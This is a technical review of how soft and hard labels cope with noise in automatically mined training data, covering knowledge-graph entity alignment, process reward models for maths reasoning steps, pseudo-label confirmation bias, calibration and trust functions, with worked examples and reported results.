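A knowledge graph stores facts about people, places and other entities. To combine two graphs, a program has to work out which entries describe the same thing, and one mistake can lead to many others. If it has grouped five records of one company and four of another, a single wrong link between the groups implies that all 20 pairs across them match. Averaging over similar examples can't correct these errors if they all come from the same mistake.

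*SE-GNN* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly adds its own matches to the training data, and explains that wrong pairs also distort the vectors used to find later matches. But links can also expose errors, so *PSQE* (2026) looks for conflicting pairs, such as one entity matched with two others, and removes questionable ones.

Removing both links in a conflict may discard useful information. Suppose a miner matches entity A with B at confidence 0.9 and with C at 0.6, but A can have only one counterpart. If the scores are calibrated, based on independent evidence and computed without accounting for the conflict, the chance that only B is right is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. For C it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and for neither 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Dividing each by the total gives 78% for B, 13% for C and 9% for neither. A soft target could keep these probabilities.

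*Learning with Dual-level Noisy Correspondence for Multi-modal Entity Alignment* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses soft targets for entities with text and images. Its method, RULE, computes an uncertainty score and a consensus score for each link. Uncertainty is high when an entity resembles none of the candidates in the other graph. Consensus is the similarity between the two linked entities. Both are necessary because uncertainty can also be low when an entity closely resembles a candidate other than the one it is linked to.

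Links with high uncertainty get a weight of zero. Links with low uncertainty and high consensus keep their hard label. The rest get a blend of the hard label and the model's prediction, with the consensus as the hard label's share. For example, suppose the consensus is 0.2, and the model gives the linked entity a probability of 0.1 and another entity 0.8. The target is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 for the linked entity and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the other.

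Li and colleagues estimated that over half of the correspondences in the ICEWS benchmarks are already wrong. They corrupted another 50% of the data in one of these benchmarks and measured how often the true counterpart ranked first.

| Training | Without entity names | With entity names |
|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error on the links | 31.6% | 82.3% |
| Consensus only | 48.3% | 87.7% |
| Uncertainty only | 53.5% | 93.6% |
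| Both (RULE) | 58.2% | 97.7% |

RULE's gains over hard labels are large, but much of the improvement probably comes from ignoring links too unreliable to learn from. Adding consensus, which brings in the blended target, raised scores by 4 to 5 points over uncertainty alone. The versions also use different losses, so this is only a rough estimate of what the soft target adds. RULE's lead over other published methods comes partly from using a large vision-language model at test time, which added 1.7 points in the test without names.

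### When the test data have missing links

Missing links can also make a test misleading. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation*, Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026) label objects in photographs automatically. A detection model called Grounding DINO proposes the objects, and people check a small sample. The method spreads their answers to similar objects as soft labels and combines these with the detector's calibrated confidence.

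Klees and colleagues compared spreading the answers with attaching hard labels to the checked objects. On three of four datasets, the soft labels were closer to the spread of answers from at least 11 human annotators. But on two of those three, both of street scenes, the hard labels ranked the detections better. As in the earlier comparisons, soft labels were more useful for estimating probabilities than for picking the best answer.

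A detector trained on automatic labels reached an average precision of 40.5% on COCO, the dataset behind the captions above, using human labels for 1% of the images. A detector trained on all the human labels reached 40.9%, and one trained on Grounding DINO's own labels reached 40.1%. Most of the success therefore came from Grounding DINO, the pretrained model.

On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, Klees and colleagues found that whether automatic labels did better than human ones depended on the annotations used for testing. With the original test annotations, one detector reached 77.7% when trained on the original human labels and 31.1% when trained on automatic ones. With more thorough annotations, which include objects that the original annotators had left out, the detector trained on human labels fell to 22%, and detectors trained on automatic labels did better. The original test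 had apparently penalised them for finding real objects that its annotations omitted.

For scientific facts, a complete test set may be impossible. In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) predict relations between biomedical entities from about 7 million statements found in research papers. They don't assume that an unreported relation is false, and they give unlabelled pairs less weight in training. However, their benchmark counts a prediction as wrong if no later paper reports it. They tested three of the system's predictions in the laboratory and confirmed two interactions that the benchmark would have counted as errors because no paper had reported them.

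## Do soft labels help when reasoning steps are graded automatically?

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a maths problem. Engineers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to reward a language model for sound steps during training, or to find where a solution goes wrong. Training a process reward model requires a label for every step. People labelled about 800,000 steps for PRM800K, a 2023 dataset. Checking competition mathematics line by line is slow and takes skill, so many later datasets use labels generated by a program.

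The usual soft label is a poor guide to whether a reasoning step is correct, because it also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is. Soft labels can still help, mainly when engineers adjust them or use them only for steps whose labels are doubtful.

### Counting successful continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) is an early example of automatic step labelling. A language model receives the problem and the solution up to a certain step, then finishes the solution several times. The program compares each final answer with the known one. This is called Monte Carlo estimation, meaning estimation by random sampling. If s of K continuations reach the right answer, the two kinds of label are:

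hard label = 1 if s is at least 1, otherwise 0

soft label = s/K

*Math-Shepherd* used hard labels for convenience, because they work with ordinary language-model training code.

Suppose a correct step leads to 3 successes in 8 because the rest of the problem is difficult, and a wrong step leads to 1 success in 8 because the model corrected the mistake once. The gradients below are for a model that gives both steps a score of 0.5.

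| | Correct step, 3 of 8 | Wrong step, 1 of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Gradient with hard label | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient with soft label | +0.125 | +0.375 |

The hard label is right about the first step and wrong about the second. The soft label ranks the two steps correctly, but it lowers both scores so much that even the correct step is scored as more likely wrong than right.

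An engineer could lower the cut-off for calling a step wrong, but no single cut-off suits every problem. The model might recover from a wrong step 6 times in 8 on an easy problem, but reach the right answer from a correct step only once in 8 on a hard one. The wrong step would then get a much higher soft label than the correct one.

Labels based on only eight continuations are also noisy. If the long-run success rate is 3/8 for a correct step and 1/8 for a wrong one, the wrong step gets more successes than the correct one about 6% of the time. It gets at least one success, and therefore a hard label of 1, about 66% of the time. Sampling more continuations makes the soft label more precise, but it also makes the wrong step more likely to get a hard label of 1, with the probability reaching about 99% at 32 continuations.

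### The Qwen study

The most detailed comparison is in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team started with about 500,000 problems with known answers. Qwen models wrote six to eight solutions to each problem and eight continuations from each step. The team removed every step after the first one with no successful continuations, then trained one model on hard labels and another on soft labels. They trained a third on PRM800K's human labels, which came to about 264,000 samples after they removed duplicates of test problems. All three models had seven billion parameters.

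The main test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts an error-free one. The problems range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
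|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, hard | 77.0 | 45.8 | 17.9 | 20.2 | 40.2 |
| Monte Carlo, soft | 77.1 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 40.2 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Models trained on hard and soft Monte Carlo labels had the same average score, far below that of a model trained on a smaller set of human labels. The Monte Carlo labels gave better results than the human labels only on the easiest problems. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on hard labels accepted 28% of the sound solutions, compared with 87% for the model trained on human labels. One would expect this if many correct steps in hard problems had no successful continuations, so the model learned to reject them.

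Soft labels did not make the models better at choosing answers. When each model picked one of eight solutions to a problem, average accuracy was 65.5% with hard labels, 64.4% with soft labels and 64.9% with human labels. Taking the most common answer reached 66.2%.

The comparison between hard and soft labels doesn't fully isolate the effect of label type, because the team used cross-entropy for the hard labels and squared error for the soft ones. But the problem with Monte Carlo labels doesn't depend on the choice of loss function. In another test, the team had a larger language model directly judge every step of 860,000 solutions. Training on the judge's labels gave an average F1 of 46.5, compared with 40.1 for Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions.

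### Hard labels win after filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. Training on these worked much better than training on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as training on the judge's labels for the full set.

They repeated the comparison of hard and soft labels on a larger collection, which the filter cut from 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Before filtering, the two kinds of label performed similarly. After filtering, both performed better, but hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones on ProcessBench and at choosing answers.

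Their main explanation is that a step is either correct or not, whereas the share of successful continuations predicts what will happen later. If many correct steps have targets well below 1, the model has more trouble separating them from wrong steps. They also note that a share based on only 8 continuations is a rough estimate.

Another of their results supports this explanation. For models trained on Monte Carlo labels, ranking whole solutions by the score of the last step worked best. For models trained on human or judge labels, multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one worked better. If a score estimates the chance of finishing correctly, the last one already reflects all the earlier steps, but if it estimates whether a single step is correct, the ranking has to take every step's score into account.

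The worked example suggests why filtering changed the result. Suppose the wrong step with 1 success is followed by a step with none. The Monte Carlo labels mark the second of these steps as the first error, but the judge marks the first, so the filter drops the solution. It can keep a solution containing the correct step with 3 successes. The filter therefore removes many cases in which the soft label was closer to the truth, and keeps cases in which the hard label is exactly right and the soft label is 0.375.

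Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which required more successes before a step counted as correct. Requiring two successes would label both steps in the example correctly, but in the experiments, results got steadily worse as the threshold rose. Most steps in these datasets are correct, so a stricter rule probably introduces more labeling errors than it fixes.

The final seven-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered hard labels, reached an average F1 of 73.5. The judge that helped filter its data scored 61.2 on the same test, so agreement between two flawed sources was more useful than the judge alone.

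### Comparisons that favour soft labels

Two other studies used no filter of this kind and found that soft labels worked better than hard labels. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), a model trained on soft labels correctly classified 70.1% of the steps in a small test set, compared with 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for a loss that compares pairs of steps.

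*MM-PRM* (2025) compared soft and hard labels on maths problems that include images, using six ways of combining step scores to choose an answer. Accuracy was higher with soft labels in all six cases, by 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points. Averaging the step scores gave 43.0% accuracy with soft labels and 34.4% with hard ones.

These results conflict with the tie Zhang and colleagues found before filtering, but not with their results after filtering. In unfiltered data, a step gets the same hard label whether one attempt in 8 recovers by luck or all 8 succeed. A soft label distinguishes these cases, which may help more than the errors it introduces hurt. *MM-PRM* also measured final answers, and the chance of finishing correctly is more relevant to those than to finding errors.

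### Softening only the steps near the error

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often Monte Carlo labels put the first error in the wrong place, using ProcessBench, where the true location is known. The noise rate was 51.8% when a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the continuations and 56.2% when a Llama model of similar size did.

On problems the model rarely solved, the labels tended to mark an error too early, because the model failed even when it started from correct steps. On problems it usually solved, the labels more often marked the error too late, because the model could repair a wrong step. These late labels were usually off by only a few steps.

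SCAN therefore uses problems that the model usually solves. If a solution reaches the right answer, the method counts all its steps as correct. If it doesn't, the method finds the first step with no successes and softens the labels only from two steps before it. Earlier steps keep hard labels. The soft label is

min(share of successes / model's success rate on the whole problem, 1)

The division removes some of the effect of difficulty. If the model solves the problem 75% of the time, the correct step in the example gets a target of 0.5 instead of 0.375, and the wrong step gets 0.17 instead of 0.125. If the correct step comes well before the suspected error, its target is 1.

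With 101,000 solutions labelled by a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, SCAN reached an average F1 of 56.8, about the same as with human labels. Adding solutions from two other models brought the total to 197,000 and the score to 59.1. On OlympiadBench, however, the version trained on the larger set accepted only 47.8% of sound solutions and scored 45.9, compared with 50.7 for the model trained on human labels.

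Ding and colleagues also varied the distance over which they softened labels. Using soft labels throughout did harm, as Zhang and colleagues also found. Using hard labels throughout led the model to overfit the noise, so they are not the best choice for unfiltered data. A distance of two steps was a good compromise.

They then added a filter that used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge. With 100,000 solutions in each training set, the filtered data gave an F1 of 60.8 with SCAN and 52.5 without it. So a partly soft scheme can still help after filtering, but SCAN also changes which solutions enter the training set, and this test doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the labels.

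The method accepts every solution that reaches the right answer, so it can't catch a wrong step in one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which learns step scores from final answers alone, also has to assume that such solutions are correct. These errors are hard to detect with Monte Carlo labels in general. ProcessBench includes 521 of these cases, and a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in only 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

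### More continuations for uncertain steps

If 8 continuations are too few, one solution is to use more where the result is unclear. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with 6 continuations per step and add more, up to about 32, until the estimate is precise enough. Steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 continuations on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about 7. They then use the estimated success rate directly as a soft label.

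The gain in precision is limited. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.56 wide for 3 successes in 8 and still 0.32 wide for 12 successes in 32.

Ma and colleagues tested their model by having it choose among four solutions to each problem. Across four language models, average accuracy was 0.8 to 3.3 points higher than with a process reward model trained on human labels. However, the training problems included MATH500, one of the four test sets, so the averages are probably too favourable. The competing models also learned from different solutions, so the gain can't be credited to soft labels.

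Better sampling also does not address the main objection. Even with unlimited continuations, the label of the correct step in the example would converge to 0.375, a poor target for recognising correct steps. Ma and colleagues argue that uncertain labels near 0.5 have a weaker effect on training, but this is true only when the model's own score is also near 0.5. If the model rightly gives the correct step 0.95, the gradient is +0.575, which pushes the score strongly in the wrong direction.

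### Hard labels on which two models agree

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps hard labels and tries to make them more accurate. A weak model and a strong model each continue the reasoning from every step, and the method uses only the steps that get the same label from both.

The two models tend to make opposite mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The weak model continues with the error, while the strong one corrects it and reaches the right answer. A step is therefore probably correct if even the weak model can reach the right answer from it, and probably wrong if even the strong model always fails.

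On solutions to 50 problems with human labels, the weak model's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong model's 83.4%. Where the two models agreed, accuracy was 94.1%. Combining two weak models gave only 82.3% and two strong ones 85.6%, so the difference in ability between the models matters more than adding a second model.

The improvement in the final model was smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 selected samples and used it to choose among eight answers to each problem with images. On two benchmarks, this was 0.6 to 1.2 points more accurate than using a model trained on 5,000 random samples. The selected samples gave 75.2% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 75.5% for 300,000 ordinary samples, and both sets gave 46.4% on the other. The selected samples took about one forty-fifth of the computing time to produce. These results show that a few accurate hard labels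 can replace many noisy ones, but the study did not train a model on soft labels for comparison.

### Replacing labels with the model's own scores

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) began with hard labels for about a million steps in 128,000 solutions and corrected them in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it succeeded by correcting the step being graded. If so, the continuation counts as a failure. The wrong step in the example then goes from 1 success to 0, and its hard label changes to 0. The correct step keeps its 3 successes and its label of 1.

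The second stage deals mainly with correct steps from which the model failed to finish the solution. The researchers train a process reward model on the corrected labels, then replace any label that differs from the model's score by more than 0.3 with that score. For example, a step with label 0 and a score of 0.8 gets a new label of 0.8. They repeat this twice with smaller limits, 0.2 and then 0.1.

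| Training labels | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when choosing among eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the check for self-correction | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After replacement with the model's scores | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Each stage contributed about half of the gain in F1. A simple vote for the most common answer was right 75.8% of the time, and even the final model barely improved on that.

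In one example, one step of a solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The model trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model scored it 35.8.

Xie and colleagues justify the second stage by saying that few wrong labels remain after the first, but their measurements don't really support this. On human-checked steps, the corrected labels were at most 71% accurate, whichever models wrote and judged the solutions. Replacing labels still worked, probably because the model had learned patterns shared by many correctly labelled steps before it memorised the errors.

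The new targets are soft, but they come from a trained model's score for the step instead of a count of successes. The published comparison doesn't include a version with these targets rounded to 0 or 1, so the gain may come mostly from correcting the labels rather than from keeping them soft.

### Do these results overturn the Qwen finding?

The four studies don't overturn Zhang and colleagues' finding, although SCAN narrows it. *Athena* and the first stage of the noise-aware method support cleaning hard labels. Adaptive search makes the success rate more precise without changing what it measures. SCAN provides the best evidence for soft labels, but it rescales them and uses them only near a suspected error. None of the four repeats Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which trained on the same judge-filtered solutions and changed only whether the labels were hard or soft.

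Results from other methods suggest that the share of successes is the weak point. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores a step by how much it moves the model towards the known answer, and reached an average F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for Monte Carlo labels. *FreePRM* (2025) used no step labels and scored 24.1 points higher than a model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels.

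A better soft label would estimate the probability that the step is correct. Suppose human checkers found that 90% of steps with 3 successes in 8 were correct, but only 40% of those with 1 success in 8. The calibrated targets would then be 0.9 and 0.4 instead of 0.375 and 0.125. An engineer could estimate these probabilities from a modest sample of human-checked steps, ideally separately for easy and hard problems.

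The unadjusted share of successes is still a sensible target for a program that searches for solutions and must choose which partial one to continue, because that choice should depend on the chance of finishing correctly.

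## When does confidence endorse the wrong label?

Confidence endorses the wrong label when it comes from the same source as the error. A model that has learned a mistake from its training labels usually predicts it as confidently as a correct answer. Any targets or weights based on that confidence then reinforce the mistake. Filters that use only the model's own predictions miss many of these errors. Hand-checked examples catch more of them because they contain information that the mined labels lack.

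### Confirmation bias, round by round

Confirmation bias can strengthen an error from one round to the next. For example, a miner might be given 100 question-passage pairs in which the passage contains the answer but is about a different subject. None of them is a match, but the miner labels 55 of them "match". If the model can't tell the pairs apart, it learns the proportion of "match" labels and gives every pair a match probability of 0.55.

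The engineer now collects 100 more pairs of the same kind, and the model labels them. It gives "match" the higher probability for every pair, so hard pseudo-labels add 100 errors. The next model trains on all 200 pairs, 155 of them labelled "match", and gives each pair a match probability of 0.78. It then labels another 100 pairs, and the process repeats. The table shows the match probability after each round.

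| Round | Hard pseudo-labels, 55 errors at the start | Hard pseudo-labels, 45 errors at the start | Soft pseudo-labels, 55 errors at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The model's confidence in the wrong label has risen from 0.55 to 0.89 without any new evidence. With ten fewer errors at the start, most of the labels would have been right, and the same loop would have raised confidence in the correct label. Soft pseudo-labels leave the model's confidence unchanged, so the error remains.

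A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have rejected the first batch and stopped the loop. But if the miner had mislabelled 85 of the first 100 pairs, the first model would have given the wrong labels a confidence of 0.85, and every error would have passed the threshold. A threshold therefore stops only the errors that the model has not learned well.

### Overconfident models

Some models assign high confidence to nearly all their predictions. Liu and Liu (2025), in *When Confidence Fails*, studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of a photograph after training on few labelled images. Right and wrong predictions both clustered at high confidence, so no threshold separated them well. A strict threshold also removed the borderline regions that the network could have learned the most from.

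Recalibration is the usual remedy for overconfidence. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, chosen on a set of labelled examples. This can make soft targets more accurate, but with two classes it never changes how links rank by confidence, so a filter that keeps the 8,000 most confident links will keep the same 8,000 afterwards.

Recalibration can also make confidence less accurate if it is fitted to the wrong labels. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small dataset with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so a majority vote always gives the first. They fitted temperature scaling to the voted labels and measured the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The error fell from 3.25%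 to 1.11% when measured against the voted labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn from the annotators' actual distribution of choices.

The voted labels had made the middle cluster look certain, so the calibrator sharpened the predictions. Two other standard calibrators did the same and ended with errors of about 9.7%. A more flexible calibrator did worse than temperature scaling in the paper's other tests, presumably because it fitted the wrong target more closely. The remedy can require little annotation, since fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen annotator's answer per example worked as well as using the full spread of answers.

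Tao and colleagues studied honest disagreement, but mining errors can distort calibration in the same way. In the running example, the miner labelled every link "match". A calibrator fitted to those labels would push every confidence towards 1, and its measured fit would be excellent.

### Errors that similar inputs share

A labelling rule repeats its mistake wherever it applies, so a model can learn the mistake with high confidence.

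In *Meta Self-Refinement*, discussed in the first section, Zhu and colleagues sorted models' mistakes by the label the rules had given. On three hard tasks, the errors from ordinary training were mainly repeats of the rules' wrong labels. Where the rules were right, the models did not do much worse than one trained on clean data. COSINE, a method that trains a student on the teacher's confident predictions, reduced this copying on one task but barely affected it on the other two. On the two tasks for which they plotted accuracy against confidence, a stricter threshold didn't solve the problem, because COSINE's accuracy stayed low even among its most confident predictions.

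### A shift between the labelled and the mined data

Confidence scores can be accurate on the data an engineer checked but inaccurate on the data the miner collects. Suppose that, among links with confidence 0.9, 95% of links to encyclopaedia articles are correct but only 60% of links to forum posts are. If six-sevenths of the checked links lead to encyclopaedia articles and the rest to forum posts, 90% of them are correct and the miner appears well calibrated. If the mined links are split evenly between the two, only 77.5% are correct, although the miner still gives them all a confidence of 0.9.

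In this case only the mixture has changed. The model is the same and has memorised nothing. Checking calibration separately for each source would expose the problem, which a single figure for the whole sample would hide.

### Memorised noise

Once a network has memorised a wrong label, its prediction for that example mostly repeats the label, so agreement between the two is not evidence that the label is correct.

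Fan and Li, in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, measured how often a model confidently supports a wrong label on CIFAR-100N, where human annotators mislabelled 20,100 of the 50,000 images. Among images with a high estimated probability of being correctly labelled, the model's proposed target repeated the given label 99.7% of the time when that label was wrong. Across this whole group, including the correctly labelled images, the target was right for only 74.7% of images and wrong with high confidence for 19.2%.

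They found a similar pattern in 800 randomly chosen images from Clothing1M, the collection of shopping photographs. Among images judged clean, the targets followed the given label 93% of the time and were right 80% of the time. The reference labels in this check came from GPT-5.6, so the exact figures depend on that model's accuracy.

Wrong labels do the most damage in a network's later layers. With half of CIFAR-10's labels randomly wrong, Fan and Li compared each mislabelled image's features with the average features of its true class and of the wrong class it was labelled as. After the first block of layers, 29.0% of these images were closer to the wrong class. After the last block, which feeds the prediction, 99.7% were. But in MobileNetV2, a smaller network, only 20.9% were closer to the wrong class after the last block.

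### One score for two labels

Label blending normally uses a single score, λ, as the given label's share of the target, and the prediction gets the rest. Fan and Li point out that this treats distrust of the label as trust in the prediction.

For example, suppose that for a certain group of images the given label is right 30% of the time and the prediction is right 25% of the time. If the label gets a weight of λ = 0.3, the target puts an average of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 26.5% of its weight on the true class, compared with 30% if the label were kept unchanged. Moving weight to the prediction helps only if the prediction is more reliable than the label, which λ doesn't measure.

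TRACE, their method, gives each source its own score. Let s be the score for the given label and r the score for the prediction. The two sources get the weights

a = s for the given label

b = (1 − s) × r for the prediction

The target is (a × given label + b × prediction) / (a + b), and the example's training weight is a + b, with a minimum of 0.2. The prediction's weight, b, depends on how reliable the prediction is, not just on doubt about the given label. If neither the label nor the prediction is reliable, the example counts for less in training.

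Suppose an image has the label "otter" with a score of 0.1, and the model predicts "beaver". The table compares a high-confidence prediction with a low-confidence one.

| Model's confidence | Prediction's share of the target, one score | Prediction's share, TRACE | Training weight, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 90% | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 90% | 73% | 0.37 |

The label's score s combines three signals. The first is the usual probability that the label is clean, based on the loss. The second is how consistent an image's nearest neighbours in the batch are from the early layers to the late ones, since a mislabelled image tends to drift away from the images it first resembled. Clean but difficult images drift too, so this signal has only 30% of the weight. The third is whether TRACE's two networks prefer the same class. If they don't, TRACE halves the score.

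The prediction's score r is simply the model's highest probability. This is a weakness because a model that has memorised noise can be confident in a wrong prediction, which then still gets nearly full weight. The score is even weaker for question-passage links, since with two classes the highest probability can never be below 0.5.

### How much TRACE corrects

Fan and Li added TRACE to RoLR, one of the blending methods in the earlier benchmark comparison, and checked the proposed targets against the true classes. The middle columns cover wrong labels that the method had flagged as doubtful, where a good replacement matters most. The last two columns cover all training images.

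| Noise | Flagged errors, RoLR | Flagged errors, TRACE | All images, RoLR | All images, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 76.5% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 72.9% | 84.7% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 42.4% | 54.1% | 44.1% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100N, human errors | 59.7% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 71.2% |

On flagged errors, TRACE gained 11.7 to 16.5 percentage points with synthetic noise but only 0.70 points with human errors. Each method flags its own set of images, so any difference may come partly from which errors it flagged. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy over all the targets fell slightly, though accuracy on new images rose from 62.3% to 63.1%.

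The published counts for CIFAR-100N help explain the small gain. TRACE flagged 10,466 labels, of which 9,993 were wrong, so it rarely flagged a correct label. But it missed the other 10,107 wrong labels. Subtracting the flagged cases from the totals shows that the model's target repeated the wrong label in about 98% of the missed cases and gave the true class in about 2%. Human annotators tend to confuse classes that look alike, which probably makes their errors easy to learn and hard to flag.

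The separate prediction score also has little effect on test accuracy, adding only 0.2 points in the earlier test on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. Removing the neighbour signal or the agreement signal from the label's score lowered accuracy by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. Accuracy differed by 0.5 points between two versions that used the improved label score without a separate prediction score (75.4% and 75.9%), possibly because they used different losses. That difference is larger than the gain from scoring the prediction separately.

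The diagnosis that one score can't measure two things is more convincing than the remedy, because the second score is computed from the same network's output and is therefore poor evidence of that network's errors. TRACE still reduced the share of confident targets that were wrong from 8.9% to 6.2% in the same synthetic test, so the separate scores are useful when errors are random.

### Reading the teacher's internal states

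A model's internal states may reveal an error that its stated confidence hides. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested this with small language models as teachers for larger ones. Their method has four steps:

1. The teacher answers questions from a collection with known answers, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict these marks from the teacher's last-layer state at the end of its answer.
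3. The teacher answers new questions without known answers, and the trust function scores each one.
4. The student trains on the answers with the highest scores.

In one test, the teacher was a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 that answered 43.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The student had 13 billion parameters. The last column shows what share of the improvement from true labels each selection rule recovered.

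| Selection rule | Student's accuracy | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 0% |
| Random answers | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| Teacher's output confidence | 75.1% | 17.6% |
| Two teachers agree | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| Output confidence, with five solved examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 55.4% |
| Separate reward model | 78.4% | 62.2% |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 95.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 100% |

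Selecting by confidence was barely better than selecting at random. The contrast was largest, however, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a Qwen3 teacher, where selecting by confidence recovered 82.9%, less than the 86.8% recovered by random selection, and the trust function recovered 101.3%.

The multiple-choice results may also be too favourable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style collection. MMLU's auxiliary training set is about that size and contains questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, which supplied three of the five sets used to test the trust function. On those three, it separated the OLMo2 teacher's right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.996. On the other two, its AUCs were 0.78 and 0.69. If its training data included the answers to some of the test questions, 95.9%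 overstates how well it would do on new ones.

The mathematics results don't have this problem. In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher supplied answers for an eight-billion-parameter Llama student. The student solved 45.8% of the test problems before training and 51.7% after training on true labels. Training on the teacher's most confident answers instead lowered the score from 45.8% to 41.3%, below the 43.0% from training on randomly selected answers. Training on the answers selected by the trust function, from the same teacher, raised it to 51.1%, close to the result from true labels.

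In chess, where the student had to find the best move in a puzzle, the trust function's advantage over confidence was usually smaller and sometimes vanished. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student, the trust function recovered 76.1% of the gain and confidence recovered 74.7%.

A trust function needs labelled data, though the labels can come from a related collection. On chess puzzles, its AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled examples to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. It transfers poorly to a different kind of task. On multiple-choice questions, a trust function trained on MMLU had an average AUC of 0.92, while one trained on chess had 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

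Only the right-or-wrong marks are independent evidence, because the internal states come from the same teacher as the answers. The trust function learns from these marks which internal states accompany the teacher's mistakes. In the running example, an engineer would need perhaps a thousand links checked by hand, and more if the miner will run on a new kind of text.

### Agreement between models

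Agreement between models is good evidence for a label only when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each choose between "match" and "no match" and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, 94% of the labels they agree on are correct. If both models mislabel the same 10% of pairs and their remaining errors are independent, this falls to about 86%. If they make all the same mistakes, it falls to 80%, the same as for one model alone.

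Two networks trained on the same mined labels are close to the last case for systematic errors. This matches the earlier results on reasoning steps, where combining a weak model with a strong one cleaned the labels far better than combining two weak ones.

Selecting examples by teacher agreement can pick the wrong ones even when the agreed label is correct. In the multiple-choice tests by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, choosing examples on which two teachers agreed did worse than random selection for the three largest Qwen3 students. For the four-billion-parameter student, it recovered 60.5% of the gain, compared with 75.6% for random selection. This may be because teachers agree mostly on easy questions that a capable student can already answer.

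### The shape of a prediction

The highest probability doesn't depend on how the rest is divided among the other classes. A model might give three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Confidence is 0.8 in both cases, but the second-highest probability is larger in the second.

Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, measure this with the variance of the remaining probabilities, which is 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. They compare the prediction p with an ideal target that leaves the top class unchanged and spreads the rest evenly. Approximating the cross-entropy between them gives a score whose main terms are

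−log p_max + (K − 1)² × variance / (2(1 − p_max))

where K is the number of classes and a lower score means a more reliable prediction. The first prediction scores 0.22 and the second 0.32. The penalty for a given variance grows with confidence, so a nearly certain prediction can afford almost no rival. The method uses the two terms to divide each batch into a reliable and an unreliable group, then gives each prediction a weight according to how close it lies to the reliable one.

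In a test on labelling pixels in photographs, Liu and colleagues grouped the predictions by the rule that accepted them. They measured accuracy as the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Predictions used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.95, accepted by CoVar | 78.9% |
| All with confidence at least 0.95 | 77.2% |
| All accepted by CoVar, including less confident ones | 79.8% |

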